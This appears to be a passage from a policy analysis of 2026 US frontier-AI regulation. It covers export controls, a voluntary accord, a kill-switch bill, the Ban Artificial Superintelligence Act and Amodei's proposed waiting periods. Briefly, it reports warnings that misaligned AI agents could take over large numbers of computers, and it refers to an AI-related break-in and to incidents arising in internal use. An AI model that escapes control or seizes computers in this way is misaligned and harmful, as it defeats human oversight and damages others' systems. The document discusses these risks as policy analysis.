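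In early June Trump signed an order that dealt more directly with frontier models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that it asked developers to let the government review advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency would develop classified tests to decide which models to review. This appears to be Executive Order 14409. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that order rules out mandatory licensing before release and rejects "overly burdensome" regulation. A company could therefore decline the review and still release its model.

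That same month, the administration imposed export controls on two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Export controls apply to foreigners, but presumably Anthropic could not serve the American public without also serving some foreigners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal software company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

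The episode complicates the claim that the government rejected licensing. For a few weeks, Anthropic needed official permission to sell its best models, but there was no published standard for getting it. Under a licensing law, a company would at least know which tests its model had to pass and where to appeal. An administration that dislikes licences could still prefer case-by-case control, because it lets officials act quickly against one model without creating an agency that might restrict all of them.

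By September the chief executives were asking for a slower pace. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On 29 September he and six executives signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press lists the executives as Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relies mostly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

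The accord calls for outside auditors, which most companies had not accepted in 2024. But a company can ignore the accord without breaking the law, whereas SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory and let the attorney general sue.

### Bills that stop short of a ban

Hawley, who had proposed a licensing agency with Blumenthal in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no further progress.

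A House draft had better prospects because Obernolte, a senior Republican on AI policy, was behind it. He had argued in 2024 for relying on existing regulators, and he worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on rules for frontier developers. Their draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), came out two days after Trump's June order. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years.

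In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop frontier models. They could still regulate models already in use and apply general laws to AI. Labour groups and AI safety advocates objected to the suspension. The proposal was better than the one the Senate rejected in 2025, which offered nothing in return, but it would have suspended state rules before anyone knew whether the federal ones worked.

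After the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to shut down or slow their models. Nineteen months earlier, the House task force that Lieu led with Obernolte had not proposed any power to stop a model.

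A shutdown power is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time and the model is still on computers the company controls. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills. None of the bills had become law by early December.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

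Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to go much further. On 3 September 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

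The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold and a tenth of the one in Biden's order. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy any they had not already released. People could keep using existing models.

The pause would end only when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department's head would adjust the compute threshold every year, so it would become outdated more slowly than the one in Romney's bill, which only Congress could have changed.

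This way of ending a pause would let a president who opposed the department prolong the halt by leaving its posts empty. A president eager to restart training could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. Even with goodwill, setting up a new department would probably take longer than the six months the 2023 letter asked for.

The European AI Act explicitly exempts research. The sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists no such exemption, and the pause applies to training itself, so a company could not train a covered model even just to study it. The ban on modification would also cover open-weight models above the threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B, but not DeepSeek's R1, which would be below it. A graduate student who fine-tuned a copy of a covered model to study its safeguards would apparently break the law,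 even though the fine-tuning would use very little computation.

The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this already described the best models on the market. The definition in the sponsors' later release covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

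The narrower wording is an improvement, but a developer would need to know before training a model whether it could disempower humanity, and nobody has a reliable test for that. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Read broadly, that might include the coding models that companies use every day. The new department would have to decide which of these models to restrict.

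Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in Romney's bill. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from working in AI for ten years. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep superintelligence from being built elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries joining.

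Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their statements are hard to dismiss as marketing because they risked their standing at work by making them, but a few endorsements don't show what their colleagues think.

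### Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping

Amodei had been asking for more regulation since June, when he proposed mandatory testing by third parties. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies should slow down as well.

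He said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a more capable system might do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" for safety research, he thought it could greatly reduce the risk.

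The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

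The companies would need the government's help to agree on a slower pace, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted a waiver. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, a predictable reaction given that Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China.

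His second essay, on 30 November, dealt with legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it had approved, would test and audit models, and officials could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
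- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials could halt them.

Amodei's proposal is much stronger than anything Anthropic supported in 2024. Like Romney's December bill, it would let companies proceed unless officials objected. The office in Romney's bill could have blocked only releases, while Amodei's proposal also covers internal use. The European law is unclear about internal use, and most of the 2026 incidents began there.

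He wanted all this to add to existing law rather than replace it. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He continued to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believed companies could build it safely.

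Anthropic adopted some of the measures. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. It had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. It also began a trial in which a new frontier model cannot contribute to more capable models for 14 days. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) notes that safety work is exempt from the 14-day limit, and that Amodei said no security breach had prompted the training delay.

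### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Its effect depends on how quickly AI can build AI. Suppose that a company starts each new model only when the wait for the last one is over. If building a model takes b days and the wait is w days, it can produce

365 ÷ (b + w)

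models a year:

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If a developer produces one model every six months, a 90-day wait cuts its output by a third, and Anthropic's 14 days hardly matter. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the 90-day wait would cut output by nine tenths. The rule would therefore slow development far more in the situation Amodei fears most than in ordinary times.

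The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working during the wait using older models. The rule also doesn't limit how much each model can improve on the last. And a regulator would have to decide what counts as a much more capable model. A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait unless the law counted those steps together.

### Too weak, too late or too much

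Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the waits were too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table supports his claim, since a company that cut the time it takes to build a model from 180 days to ten would still produce almost twice as many models with a 90-day wait as it had before with none. Amodei could answer that an agency may extend the wait, but then the outcome would depend more on the agency than on the law.

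Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued against judging models one at a time. They said scientists cannot reliably tell what a model might do, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". MIRI doubted the senators' plan in 2024 because of the same gap in knowledge. This gap also counts against Amodei's tests, but less against the waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone finds a problem. Casar drew the simpler conclusion that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

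In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported most of the principles but doubted that companies would feel much pressure from them. He pointed out that a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and means little. In his account, Anthropic itself had written one framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually used. He also thought the companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

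Mowshowitz's most useful question was whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei gave three reasons against a pause, and only one of them, the fear of authoritarian states, would no longer apply if everyone stopped together. If he would still oppose a pause on those terms, then better verification would not change his mind, and much of the argument about China is irrelevant.

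Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the essay very good but said that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei proposed nearly the opposite a month later. Bullock did not believe the company had backed the draft by mistake.

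Bullock went too far in claiming that everything about Anthropic's lobbying showed that it wanted to race with as little oversight as possible. The company endorsed SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws. But Bullock also proposed a fair test, in which somebody would write the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic would say whether it supports it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had reasons both to look responsible and to avoid a law that would slow its growth.

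Others objected to any legal speed limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but never discussed the officials who could switch it off. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The first complaint is strong after June, when officials withdrew Anthropic's models and restored them within weeks. The second matters more to a company approaching the frontier than to a start-up like his, which the rules would not cover.

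The New Indian Express raised a problem with enforcing an agreement with China. Amodei's model for one was the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a successor model or answering users' questions. The same article argues that sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing would do more for an agreement than restricting China's access to chips.

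Anthropic's competitors did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can probably withstand one such delay, but it can't delay often unless its competitors slow down too.

### A new Congress without an agreement

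Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when they take control in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda on the first day.

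That is unlikely, given the votes required. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Milder rules might attract that many. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its leaders.

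Congress is closest to agreeing on limiting China's access to advanced chips. After a scandal involving Nvidia, members of both parties tried to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders supported this. Official records had shown that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Amodei also wants these controls, but they would not slow American developers.

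In early December, the Associated Press found several ideas for domestic rules in circulation, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a shutdown switch. Lawmakers had not settled on a combination or decided who would write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. The Senate working group had run into the same problem in 2024.

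The dispute over state laws was also unresolved, although the proposals had moved in the states' favour during the year:

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June | Blocks laws on developing frontier models for three years |
| Industry draft, October | Blocks certain laws |
| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November | Blocks only laws weaker than the federal one |
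| Amodei's principles, November | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is another bill by Trahan and Obernolte. Trahan's new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Blocking only weaker state laws would change little, since a company that followed the stricter federal law would usually satisfy them anyway. It would also fail to create the single set of national rules that many Republicans and companies want from a federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.
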